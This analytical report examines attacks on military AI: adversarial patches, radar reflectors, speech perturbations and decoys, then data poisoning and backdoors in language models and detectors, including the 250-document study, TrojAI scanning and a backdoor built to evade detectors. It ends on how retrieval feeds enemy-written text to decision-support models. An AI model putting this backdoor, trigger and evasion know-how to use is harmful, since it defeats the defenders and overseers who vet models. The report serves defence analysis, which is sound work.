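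Images from a low-flying drone show much more detail. With the camera that Shrestha and colleagues simulated, one metre of roof spans about 36 pixels from a height of 20 metres and 12 pixels from 60 metres. Their two-metre patch fooled the vehicle-marking model 69.1 per cent of the time between 19 and 30 metres, but only 3.6 per cent of the time between 50 and 63 metres. The attacker had full access to this model. Height matters mainly because it reduces resolution, so a longer lens would capture the patch in more pixels from the same height. Any height limit quoted for such an attack therefore applies only to the camera and patch tested.

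Printing was less of an obstacle than Shrestha and colleagues had reason to expect. They printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it, and found the printed colours about 46 per cent less vivid than requested. Yet when they restricted the optimisation to colours the printer could produce, the patch became stronger against three of six models of one type and weaker against some others. They tested the obvious explanations but could not account for the mixed results.

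### RAND's experiments with images

Zhang and colleagues study a scenario in which Blue, the United States, uses cameras, radar and intercepted signals to search for a valuable enemy asset. AI sorts the data, and people confirm what it finds. Red, the enemy, wants the asset to go unnoticed. The study assumes that Red cannot alter data inside Blue's network.

Their first experiment measured how much Red gains by knowing about Blue's model. They trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a public set of some 60,000 tiny pictures of everyday objects. It labelled 73 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly. They then shifted every pixel of each picture slightly in the direction that raised the loss. When Red lacked Blue's model, it computed the shifts on a substitute it had trained.

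| What Red knew | Blue's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the parameters | 8% |
| Training data and design | 10% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Design only | 15% |
| None of these | 18% |

Full knowledge gave Red an advantage of only ten percentage points over no knowledge. This is hard to reconcile with one of the study's main conclusions, that hiding attacks are hard because they require so much knowledge. Zhang and colleagues suggest the gap was small because the pictures in CIFAR-10 are so alike that any substitute will resemble the original. When they blurred Red's training pictures to imitate an opponent with a different sensor, Blue's accuracy rose slightly, to 20 per cent. The experiment also let Red alter Blue's pictures directly, which the scenario rules out, so it is evidence about the value of information, not about hiding launchers in a field.

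One defence divided the training data between three models and kept two in reserve, in case Red stole the first. Each model then had less data to learn from, and accuracy under the no-knowledge attack fell from 18 per cent to between 10 and 12 per cent.

For the second experiment, the team drove a Jeep around a desert property in California while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet. They used detectors trained on satellite pictures, on pictures from aircraft, and on low-level drone pictures of a Humvee. Before printing any patches, they pasted them into each detector's own test pictures. They scored the results by *mean average precision*, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector draws boxes in the right places with the right labels.

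| Detector's training pictures | No patch | Random pattern | Computed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Aircraft | 45 | 27 | 0 |
| Low-flying drone | 71 | 71 | 2 |

These are the results for the larger patch. The RAND report says the digital attacks cut detection to nearly zero, but the satellite detector hardly worked to begin with. The drone detector's score collapsed mainly because the patch added false boxes, rather than hiding the Humvee. Average *recall*, the share of real vehicles for which the detector drew a box, fell only from 77 to 73 per cent. This measure includes faint detections, so some of the true boxes may have had too little confidence to be shown to an operator.

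The printed patches did much worse. According to the RAND report, they disturbed the detectors at about 100 feet, for example by making them draw two boxes on one Jeep, but had no effect above that height. According to the technical paper on the same test, the researchers could not find "a single frame in which the patches worked as intended". The two accounts may be compatible, since a detector that draws two boxes on a Jeep has been disturbed but has still detected it. Neither account describes a printed patch reliably hiding the Jeep.

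The cause seems to have been scale. The attack stopped working when Hartnett and colleagues shrank a digital patch to 89.5 per cent of its size. Printing had not ruined the patches, since close-up telephone photographs of them still produced false detections. The team had varied the size during optimisation for only one patch, which did no better. They had also aimed to raise the general loss, and acknowledged that it makes little sense to put a patch that attracts false boxes on the roof of a vehicle it is supposed to hide. Red had full knowledge of the detectors in this test, but its attack was not very suitable.

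### Other printed patches

Du and colleagues had more success with patches of similar size. They put printed sheets measuring 1.19 by 0.84 metres on the roofs of cars and filmed the cars from a tenth floor, 40 metres up, and from a drone at 60 metres. Both heights are above RAND's 100 feet (about 30 metres). The detector's average confidence in detecting the cars fell by 25 to 80 per cent, depending on the car, the light and the position of the patch.

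A car that starts with a confidence of 0.9 would drop to about 0.18 in the best of these cases and 0.67 in the worst. A detector with an alarm threshold of 0.5 would miss the car in the best case but still flag it in the worst. Some of the drop may come from covering the roof with a bright sheet, whatever its pattern. In the digital version of the test, random patterns cut confidence by 29 per cent in the street and 51 per cent in the car park, but the team did not print one to test outdoors.

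They had prepared far more carefully for the test conditions. They optimised each patch specifically to hide cars, using photographs of the same street or car park taken from the same height, with the patch at the size it would have when printed. An artillery brigade could do some of this, because it knows its own position and can fly a drone over it, but it does not choose the height or lens of the enemy's drone. Together, the two studies suggest that a printed patch can work from 60 metres under favourable conditions, but that a change of scale can easily stop it working.

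Work from 2026 has added less field evidence than its titles suggest. Woo and Lee report that digital patches on a car's roof cut a detector's mean average precision from 56 per cent to about 6 per cent, and patches around the car cut it to about 7 per cent. Random patterns in the same places cut it to 20 and 27 per cent, so most of the loss came from covering part of the scene. Woo and Lee took their table of physical results, with credit, from a 2021 paper by Du and colleagues, so it should not count as a second field test.

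Shrestha and colleagues did print patches, but put them on die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances scaled to match flight. None of the 21 attempts within the simulated range of heights succeeded. With no successes in *n* tries, the highest success rate still compatible with the result, at 95 per cent confidence, is

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}=1-0.05^{1/21}\approx 0.133$$

The simulation had predicted 12.1 per cent, below that limit, so the test was too small to tell whether printing had made the patches less effective. They warn against citing it as a result for full-size vehicles outdoors. In their simulated tests, the computed pattern raised the failure rate of detectors that draw boxes by at most 2.6 percentage points over an ordinary decal of the same size. All the large effects were against models that label individual pixels.

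### Does a 99 per cent patch expose a vehicle every 3.3 seconds?

Zhang and colleagues also argue that even an excellent patch would fail against video. Suppose that it fools the detector on 99 per cent of frames. At 30 frames a second, the detector gets the vehicle right on

$$30\times 0.01=0.3\ \text{frames a second, or one frame every 3.3 seconds}$$

They consider this enough for software to build an accurate track of the vehicle. The figure is based on the assumption, stated in a note in the report, that errors in different frames are uncorrelated.

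Without that assumption, the detector still averages 0.3 correct frames a second, but they are no longer evenly spaced, and a track depends on the spacing. Neighbouring frames resemble one another, as in the brigade's case, so the detector's successes tend to come in bunches. If the view changed enough to matter only once every three seconds, the correct frames would arrive in runs of 90, with one run every five minutes on average.

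A drone that watches the vehicle for one minute records 1,800 frames. If all of them are independent and the patch has a 99 per cent chance of working in each, the chance that it works throughout is 0.99¹⁸⁰⁰, or about one in 70 million. If the minute contains only 20 independent views, one every three seconds, the chance is 0.99²⁰, or 82 per cent. The three-second figure is invented, and the true one depends on how fast the drone moves round its target. A tester could measure it by timing the detector's runs of successes and failures in real footage. RAND had the footage, but no printed patch that worked well enough to measure.

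The argument still counts against patches, because no printed patch has come close to working on 99 per cent of views from the air. A patch that failed on a third of views would not keep an object hidden for the minute, even if the sensor got only 20 views.

### Radar and heat

To fool synthetic-aperture radar, an attacker has to change the echoes it receives, which printed ink does not do. The simplest tool is a corner reflector, three metal plates at right angles that send a radar pulse back the way it came. Zhang and colleagues calculate that one a foot wide can have a radar cross-section (a measure of echo strength) of 500 square metres, enough to obscure what is next to it.

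The researchers trained a detector on composite radar pictures of ten types of military vehicle and added simulated reflections, rather than placing reflectors in front of a real radar. The detector's mean average precision was 57 per cent on the unaltered pictures and fell to 32 per cent with a reflector at the centre of each vehicle. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. After retraining on examples with reflectors, the detector scored 56 per cent.

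Zhang and colleagues therefore consider reflectors a poor way to hide. Reflectors leave a bright spot that may draw a camera drone for a closer look, and Blue can retrain its detector to work despite them. However, the retrained detector had only been exposed to one small reflector in one position, and Red could move it or add more. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, but they expect that large enough reflectors could obscure a scene completely. Transmitters that record a radar's pulse and send back an altered copy can insert false objects anywhere in the picture. These objects would also deceive a human analyst, so Red would have no reason to design its signal to fool only the AI.

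Later work has made the simulations more realistic. Earlier attacks assumed that the attacker knew the direction the radar would look from and could point the reflectors at it. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) removed that assumption by choosing reflector positions that work on average over many directions, much as patch designers do with camera angles. In simulation, four reflectors made one classifier name the wrong type of vehicle 69.1 per cent of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of the classifier. This is a less serious failure than not detecting the vehicle at all. Lemeire and colleagues also state that every published "physical" attack on radar recognition was still a simulation, with no validated test in flight.

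Thermal cameras record heat, so an attacker has to change the temperature pattern of a surface. Researchers at Tsinghua University hid pedestrians from a detector in 2021 with a board of small light bulbs and in 2022 with clothing that contained insulating patches. Hiding a person standing near a camera is much easier than hiding a launcher with a hot engine seen from the air, and the tests provide little evidence about whether a launcher could be hidden.

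### Speech

Armies also use AI to sort intercepted radio traffic by recognising who is speaking or transcribing speech. Zhang and colleagues tested a public speaker-recognition model on recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers. They compared a computed attack, which adds noise too faint for a listener to notice, with three crude changes to the signal.

| Change to the recording | Speakers correctly identified |
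|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Computed noise | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

The sampling rate is how many times a second the equipment measures the sound. Cutting it by 10 per cent seriously impaired the model, but a listener could not hear the difference, so Red's own radio operators would still understand the message. Blue could respond by training on several sampling rates or by converting every recording to the lowest one.

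The comparison is somewhat unfair because the computed attack was designed to defeat transcription, and it did much better at that. The RAND team recorded the phrase "we plan on retreating", added the noise, and got a speech-to-text model to write "continue forward". The computed noise is also harder to detect: a simple statistical analysis distinguished the crude changes from normal recordings, but not the computed noise. However, when the team played the altered recording into a microphone and transmitted it by radio, ordinary noise destroyed the effect.

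Zhang and colleagues thought computed attacks on speech were the closest to being useful. A newer method called FAKEBOB needs only the model's answers to queries. Its reported success rates over the air were 70 to 100 per cent, but with a loudspeaker beside a microphone in a quiet room. Noise is a more basic problem for Blue. When the RAND team sent unaltered speech through a small radio transmitter, the recording arrived too noisy for the transcription software.

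### Boxes, tyres and decoys

Crude changes worked better than the computed one in the speech test, and the same may be true for images. The best-known example is a story in Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). DARPA engineers spent several days training a detector to recognise people, using Marines walking about as examples. They then challenged eight Marines to approach the detector and touch it undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree.

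A human sentry would have immediately noticed Marines giggling inside a box. The detector had learned what people look like when they walk, and the Marines deliberately caused a distribution shift by behaving in ways it had not learned to recognise. They needed neither a computer nor a copy of the model. However, the story rests on one DARPA official's recollection, without published data, and the engineers could presumably have added somersaults to the training set within a week.

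Satellite pictures from 2023 show car tyres on the wings and bodies of Russian Tu-95 bombers at Engels air base. Russia has not explained why they were put there. Observers first guessed that the tyres were meant to protect the aircraft from drones. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on the wings made it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise an aircraft, but she did not publish test results. Images of aircraft painted on the ground at Russian bases are also visible from space, but there is no public evidence on whether they have ever fooled a recognition model or a person.

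Decoys, by contrast, cause AI to raise false alarms. In RAND's scenario, people check whatever the software finds, so every convincing dummy takes up an analyst's time. If forty dummies stand among ten real launchers and the software marks all fifty, four checks in five are wasted. The Russian decoy drones in Maurin's account have the same effect on air defences.

Maurin expects detectors to learn to recognise decoys. Zhang and colleagues, who left decoys for future work, point out that this could happen quickly because each false alarm gives the defender a picture to train on. A successful hiding attack goes unnoticed, so it leaves the defender nothing to train on. Decoys should therefore lose their effectiveness faster than camouflage, provided that someone checks the alarms and sends the pictures back to the developers.

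The most useful experiment would be to photograph the same vehicle with a computed patch, then with a random pattern of the same size, then with a standard camouflage net, but nobody seems to have done this. Hartnett and colleagues wrote that a patch would be most interesting if it outperformed such cheap methods. They did not make the comparison because their patches performed too badly for it to be worthwhile.

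### Combining several sensors

Printed patches do not affect radar and corner reflectors do not affect camera images, so Zhang and colleagues recommend *sensor fusion*, in which software combines evidence from several kinds of sensor to identify what is there. They also suggest running detectors at several image scales, since a patch that works at one size will probably fail at another. They did not test either defence.

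The benefit depends on whether the sensors fail for separate reasons. Suppose that a camera, a radar and a radio receiver each miss a launcher 20 per cent of the time. If the misses are unrelated, all three miss it together only

$$0.2^3=0.008$$

or 0.8 per cent of the time. Now suppose that half of each sensor's misses have a shared cause, such as a crew that switches off its radio and parks under a bridge. All three then miss the launcher together at least 10 per cent of the time, over twelve times as often, though no single sensor has become less accurate.

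The rule for combining the three sensors' results also matters. If an alarm from any one sensor is enough, Red has to beat all three to hide, but a decoy has to fool only one. A majority vote makes decoys harder and hiding easier, because each then requires fooling two sensors. Under that rule, a crew that keeps radio silence has already beaten one sensor and needs to beat only one more to hide.

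Zhang and colleagues use the crash of an Uber test car in Arizona in March 2018 to show how such a system can go wrong without an attacker. The car had radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crossing. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, the software reclassified her at least six times. Each change erased the record of her movement, and whenever the software labelled her "other", it assumed she was standing still. It therefore never had enough history to predict that she would cross the car's path.

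RAND interprets the accident report as showing that two of the three sensor systems failed to identify the pedestrian correctly, so a majority vote would not have helped. A person walking a bicycle was unusual input for more than one of them. The car also seems to have relied on whichever sensor was reporting at the moment, without fusing their data at all. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and investigators reported that the new version would have avoided the collision. Zhang and colleagues recommend that military systems likewise keep tracking an object while its identity is uncertain.

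An attacker can also try to fool several sensors at once. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that adversarial attacks were limited to one type of sensor. In 2023, Xingxing Wei and colleagues published *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-Modal Attacks in the Physical World*, in which a piece of insulating material cut to a computed shape hid people from detectors using ordinary and thermal cameras. Armies have long used a cruder method, nets that block several kinds of sensor. Sensor fusion helps most against an attack designed for one sensor, such as a printed patch, and least when every sensor has little to detect, as when a launcher is parked in a shed with its radio off.

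## Poisoned training data and hidden backdoors

A printed patch has to fool a model that someone else has already trained, but an opponent with access to the training data can plant a backdoor that makes the model fail later, when a marking the opponent chose appears. The opponent often has to do this without knowing which system will use the data.

### How corrupted material gets in

Language models learn mostly from text that developers copy from the public web. Anyone can publish there, but a malicious page can affect a model only if a crawler copies it and the developer's filters keep it. Much early research looked at Wikipedia, which supplies only 0.067 per cent of the documents in one modern training collection. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) therefore examines material that outsiders can add to other people's web pages, and follows it through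 crawling and filtering.

The images in large public collections are often hosted on many separate websites. When an owner lets a web address expire, an attacker can buy it and serve different pictures to everyone who downloads the collection afterwards. Will Pearce described this method at a security conference in 2023, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). An army that buys satellite pictures can check that it received the file the vendor sent, but it still has to trust the vendor's storage and staff.

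A labelling contractor can poison training data by entering wrong labels, without altering the pictures. Some developers get their labels from other software, which an attacker can also exploit. The attack in *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) corrupts malware detectors through the antivirus programs that label their training files.

Someone who supplies a finished model can plant a backdoor in it without a poisoned training run. Reese and colleagues describe a technique that edits a language model's parameters directly, using 15 ordinary examples and poisoned versions of the same 15. Its success rate is often nearly 100 per cent.

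An attacker can also poison training data by staging scenes for the other side's sensors, and may not need any false labels to do it. In a hypothetical case, an army paints a white chevron on its lorries for two years, in full view of foreign satellites. Foreign analysts correctly label the vehicles as lorries, and a model trained on the images may come to treat the chevron as a sign of a lorry. When war starts, the army paints chevrons on its launchers so that the model will mistake them for lorries. This would fail if the satellites could not resolve the chevron or if the model relied mainly on the vehicle's shape. But models do learn such shortcuts by accident. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that associates cows with grass.

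### What training does with it

If a vehicle recogniser learns from 20,000 pictures and an attacker controls some of them, the attacker can try to reduce its overall accuracy, cause a targeted error or plant a backdoor.

To degrade a model's overall performance, the attacker scatters wrong labels across all types of vehicle. Many correct labels counteract each wrong label's effect on the parameters, so the damage depends largely on the share of the data that is corrupt. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures the harm to language models as a function of the percentage of data poisoned.

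To cause a targeted error, the attacker relabels only the pictures of one new launcher. If there are only 40 such pictures, mislabelling them all may be enough. A test with correctly labelled pictures of that launcher would expose the problem, but a test set from the same corrupt source would not, because the model's wrong answers would match the wrong labels.

For a backdoor, the attacker adds a trigger, such as the chevron, to pictures of many vehicles and labels them all "lorry". The finished model should satisfy

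$$f_\theta(x)=y(x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad f_\theta(\tau(x))=t$$

Here *f* is the model with parameters *θ*, *x* is a clean input and *y(x)* is its correct label. The function *τ* adds the trigger, and *t* is the output the attacker wants. Training on the mixed data pursues both aims at once, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),\,y)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(\tau(x)),\,t)\big]$$

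where *ℓ* is the loss on one example and *λ* reflects how much of the data is poisoned. The two aims hardly conflict. Clean pictures contain no chevrons, so nothing in them contradicts the rule "chevron means lorry", and the model can learn it without getting worse at anything else. The developer runs the training and does this work for the attacker unknowingly.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives an example with language models. The researchers trained small models to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. In some training examples, they put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and trained the model to agree with the user. If a user who thinks the capital of Peru is Quito asks such a model, it says Lima, but if the question begins with the phrase, it says Quito. A working backdoor succeeds nearly every time,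 while accuracy on ordinary questions remains at about 88 per cent.

A trigger can be broader than a fixed phrase or mark. Some test models in *ToxScreen* (2026) respond to any of several names for Joe Biden, to a statement that the year is 2027, or to slang. The TrojAI researchers trained a simulated vehicle to drive to a target and avoid an obstacle, but it headed for the obstacle when other moving objects flanked or tailed it in a set formation. An opponent could stage that trigger with a few vehicles, without touching the sensor.

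### The 250-document study

Until recently, researchers assumed that an attacker had to control some percentage of a language model's training text. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The amount of text grew with the model, at about 20 *tokens* (words or pieces of words) per parameter, and they also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text at random and ran each combination three times, training 72 models in total.

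Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a fixed trigger string and several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger but write normally otherwise. The researchers measured success by the rise in *perplexity*, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text had visibly broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size tested, but the attack failed with 100.

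| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
| Poisoned documents | 250 | 250 |
| Poisoned share of the text | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Backdoor works | Yes | Yes |

The number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage of the training data because it determines the attacker's workload. If an attacker needed to poison 0.1 per cent of the text, as an earlier experiment assumed, the largest model would require 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used here, whereas one person could write 250. A bigger training set also gives the attacker more places to plant poisoned documents, so the attack gets easier as models grow.

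Poisoned documents also become harder to find by sampling. If the average document had 1,000 tokens, the largest model's training set would contain about 260 million documents. An inspector who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing a poisoned one.

The result was similar in other settings. Souly and colleagues taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. They also poisoned *fine-tuning*, the later and much smaller round of training that adapts a model to a task, so that a model obeyed harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones were needed. Fine-tuning is probably more relevant to armies, since most adapt a model rather than build one.

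The study has important limits. Gibberish is simple to teach, and an analyst would notice it at once. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result does not prove 250 documents could teach a leading model something as complex as stealing data. The experiment also placed the documents directly in the training set, whereas a real attacker would lose some to filters. An attacker who expects filters to remove nine in ten can plant 2,500 to leave 250, though a filter that catches one may well catch them all.

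Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors survive the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, although *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites their study as evidence that such backdoors do. In the language-switching test, at least 1,700 further steps of clean training gradually weakened the backdoor. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), which Reese and colleagues summarise, provides better evidence of survival. With 0.1 per cent of the text poisoned, three of four planted behaviours were still measurable after fine-tuning, while the fourth, obeying harmful requests, did not persist well.

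Work from 2026 has moved on to more dangerous behaviour. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* examines whether poisoned web text can make a model that operates other software take a harmful action, even after all later training. It also cites new findings that poisoned content can get through realistic web-crawling pipelines and that the trigger need not appear in the training text, in which case searching the text for it would be useless.

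### Why an acceptance test misses a backdoor

An army buys a vehicle recogniser and tries it on 3,000 pictures drawn at random from its drones' footage. The recogniser makes no mistakes. The formula that limited the success rate of Shrestha and colleagues' printed patches now limits the failure rate, at 95 per cent confidence, to

$$1-0.05^{1/3000}\approx 0.001$$

or about 0.1 per cent. This is a sound conclusion about pictures of the kind tested. To see what it leaves out, let *q* be the share of pictures that contain a trigger, *p* the failure rate without the trigger and *s* the failure rate with it. The overall failure rate is

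$$F=(1-q)\,p+q\,s$$

During the test *q* was practically zero, because no vehicle in the footage had a chevron painted on it. The test measured *p* and gave no information about *s*. If chevrons turn up by chance in one picture in a million, the 3,000 pictures had a 0.3 per cent chance of including one. The testers would need about three million pictures for a 95 per cent chance.

On the day of the attack, the opponent paints a chevron on every launcher, so *q* equals 1 for pictures of launchers. If *s* is 95 per cent, the recogniser that passed testing without an error now mislabels 19 launchers in 20. Testing it on more random pictures would hardly have helped, because the testers needed to guess the trigger or examine the model itself.

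### TrojAI and the search for backdoors in finished models

The largest public effort to examine models for backdoors was TrojAI, which started in 2020 under the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research agency of the US intelligence community. Its researchers call a backdoor a trojan. The programme assumed that an organisation receives a finished model from outside, without the training data, and must decide whether to trust it.

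NIST and its partners built 19,264 models for the tests, about half of them with backdoors. The models included image classifiers, object detectors, malware detectors, simulated vehicles and language models of up to 9 billion parameters. In each round, the competing teams received labelled example models and wrote software to detect the backdoors. NIST ran the software on hidden models, using computers cut off from the internet, so the teams could not inspect those models by hand. Later rounds supplied fewer examples, in some cases one clean model and one poisoned one.

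The teams settled on two main methods. *Weight analysis* looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters, usually with a classifier trained on models known to be clean or poisoned. It is fast, but it works less well on large models, where a backdoor changes the overall statistics very little. *Trigger inversion* searches for a small change to the input that pushes many different inputs towards the same output. The search is much like the one for an adversarial patch, and such patches also exist for clean models, so finding one does not prove that a model is poisoned. In work on one object-detection scanner, patches fooled clean models more than half the time, while the triggers recovered from poisoned models often worked only 50 to 70 per cent of the time.

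TrojAI scored detectors mainly by the chance that they rate a random poisoned model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. These are some of the better results:

| Models inspected | Score |
|---|---|
| Image classifiers, September 2022 | 0.96 (average of the leading team's better detectors) |
| Detectors of malware in PDF files, December 2022 | Up to 0.99 |
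| Object detectors, February 2023 | 0.93 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 1.00 |

The perfect score came from a test on only 12 models, all with fixed phrases as triggers and fixed sentences as planted outputs. The winning detector, BAIT, looks for the planted sentence instead of the trigger. Given the first word of that sentence, a backdoored model tends to complete the rest with unusual confidence, even without the trigger, so BAIT tries each word in the vocabulary as the start. BAIT would presumably miss a backdoor that makes a model leave one unit out of a summary, because there is no fixed sentence to complete.

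Detectors did much worse on unfamiliar backdoors. When NIST tested detectors from three image-classification rounds on models from the other rounds, many that had done well in their own round did poorly, though one group's entries improved over time. The researchers then tried the four detectors with perfect scores on language models whose backdoors worked less than 95 per cent of the time. Results varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. In an earlier round of question-answering models, weaker backdoors had made little difference. Weak backdoors deserve more testing than they have had, because a trigger that hides seven launchers in ten could still be useful to a brigade.

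An attacker can also design a backdoor to evade a known detector. One TrojAI team did this with GRASP, a method that makes the model respond less sharply to small changes around the trigger. It defeated trigger inversion methods that follow the gradient of the loss.

False alarms are likely to make up a larger share of all alarms in practice than in the competition. Suppose that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 95 per cent of these but wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean models. Of 100,000 models, it would flag 95 poisoned and 4,995 clean ones, so about one alarm in 54 would be correct. Investigating every alarm would be impractical for a public model library but feasible for an army that buys ten models a year.

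Removing a backdoor is harder than finding one. TrojAI scored each repair by multiplying the share of the backdoor's success it eliminated by the share of ordinary accuracy it preserved, so a perfect repair scores 1. One method scored 0.97 on image classifiers, but the best entry on a published leaderboard for language models scored 0.52. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal remains unsolved and that nobody can be certain a repaired model is clean. They also call large language models "a security crisis". The perfect detection score doesn't contradict this, because it came from a test on 12 models with fixed phrases as triggers, which provides little evidence about larger models or triggers based on abstract ideas.

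### Provenance, filters and scanners

A *provenance record* lists where each item of data came from, who handled or labelled it, and when. It can include a *hash*, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. A hash made when a collection was first assembled would expose pictures that someone had swapped after buying an expired web address, but not pictures that were misleading from the start, as in the chevron example, where the provenance record would be accurate. After an attack, the record still helps by showing which other pictures came from the same source and which models need retraining.

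*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), recommends requiring such records from the time a dataset or model is created. Hershkovitz argues that perfect trust in data is unrealistic, and that agencies should know where their data came from, how far to trust it and what to do when that trust fails.

Data filtering removes suspicious examples before training. Many filters compare the data with a set of verified examples. *SAGE* (2026) notes that some methods need only 100 of these, while another uses 20 per cent of the whole training set by default. That method's accuracy fell from about 0.9 to 0.7 as the verified share shrank towards 0.5 per cent. Filters that don't need verified examples tend to discard a lot of clean data. This would be a serious loss for an army, because the pictures that look most unusual may be its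 only ones of a new launcher or of tanks in snow.

*TraceGuard* (2026) points out that filters also tend to score each example separately, whereas poisoning works through the combined effect of many examples that may each look normal. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* tested six defences against its attack on malware detectors, and none consistently stopped it. In one of the better cases, a filter reduced the attack's success rate against one detector to 55 per cent. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) gave some defenders full knowledge of the attack and its target, and still concluded that poisoning can survive defences applied to the data.

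A filter that removes nearly all poisoned data may still leave enough for a backdoor to work. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026) reports a filter that removed over 98 per cent of poisoned recordings in most cases, and never more than 8 per cent of the clean ones. But a few dozen poisoned recordings were enough to raise the attack's success rate sharply. In one test, removing 99 per cent left 54 poisoned recordings, which implies that the attacker started with about 5,400. Removing 98 per cent would have left 108. If a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned examples, the number remaining is a better measure of the defence than the percentage removed.

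*Model scanning*, the approach TrojAI tested, can find a backdoor without the training data, but usually only a kind the scanner's designers anticipated. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers had planted a harmless trigger during its initial training. The trigger, a Latin phrase of nine tokens, makes the model switch from English to French. Its signal travels separately from the model's normal representation of language, so a scanner that looked for signs of French in the middle layers would find nothing.

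### Is poisoning a strategic weakness?

Hershkovitz argues that poisoning threatens governments and armies because they depend on data and models they do not control. A poisoner only has to leave material where a future developer will collect it, whereas a conventional cyberattack requires a way into a protected system and propaganda requires people to read it. The user never sees the original manipulation, and analysts who check the model's answer against Wikipedia may be consulting the same corrupted source. A backdoor can also lie dormant until a crisis, which would suit a state that wants it in place before a war. Poisoning also costs attackers much less than detection and repair cost defenders.

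Hershkovitz's four main cases are weaker than his argument, because none comes from a battlefield or involves a hidden trigger in a military system. In 2016, users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce offensive messages. A 2018 study showed that altered medical data could mislead a model that recommends doses of the drug warfarin. In 2023, work on Wikipedia and on LAION, a public image collection, showed how changes to widely copied sources could enter training data. The fourth case, the Russian-linked Pravda Network, is a real influence operation that has placed material in open sources, including Wikipedia. Hershkovitz says this material may later enter training data or reach a model that looks up documents while in use.

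There is no publicly confirmed case of poisoned training data affecting a military system in war. Reese and colleagues report that hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild", and that TrojAI's detectors found no coordinated attack in the public models they examined. This is limited reassurance, given how those detectors performed on unfamiliar backdoors. A victim might also never discover an attack, or might keep it secret.

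The stronger objection is that an army normally keeps its own pictures of enemy vehicles, and their labels, on closed networks that are hard for an attacker to reach. Poison in public data can still reach a closed system through the base model, but the attacker has to choose the trigger without knowing what the army will use the model for. The backdoor then has to survive the developer's filters and fine-tuning, and then the army's own training. The attacker cannot check whether it has survived, so planning an offensive around it would be a considerable risk.

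Hershkovitz's argument is most convincing for systems built on public text, such as an assistant that summarises foreign news, and for attacks that don't need to hit a particular target. It is less convincing for a vehicle recogniser trained on an army's own pictures, unless the attacker can stage scenes for the army to photograph or recruit an insider. Reese and colleagues mention a report that an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance sabotaged the training of its models. A bribed labeller could sabotage an army's models in the same way, and would know which dataset they were corrupting and what it was for.

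## Attacks on language models used for analysis and command decisions

Anyone can try to influence the answers of a language model that reads documents for an analyst by writing something it will read. The model is easier to reach this way than through poisoned training data, because it takes in new material every day, some of it from the enemy. An attacker who poisons training data has to guess, perhaps years ahead, which system will be trained on it.

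### From collection to a commander's decision

A decision-support system built on a language model works in up to five steps. *Collection* gathers raw material such as intercepted messages, satellite images, captured documents and social media posts. *Retrieval* picks out the few items relevant to a question, since no model can read millions of documents for each question. The model then writes a *summary* of those items and, in some systems, a *recommendation*, such as a ranked list of targets. In *human review*, an analyst or officer accepts the result, rejects it or asks again.

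Retrieval software commonly cuts documents into passages and turns each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same with the question, then scores every passage by how nearly the two lists point in the same direction:

$$\mathrm{score}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

Here *q* is the list for the question and *d* is the list for the passage, and a perfect match scores 1. The software combines the best-scoring passages, perhaps ten or twenty, with the question and the developers' standing instructions, and gives the whole text to the model. The score measures only relevance, so unless the developers add a separate check, a passage from a stranger's blog can outrank one from the army's own scouts.

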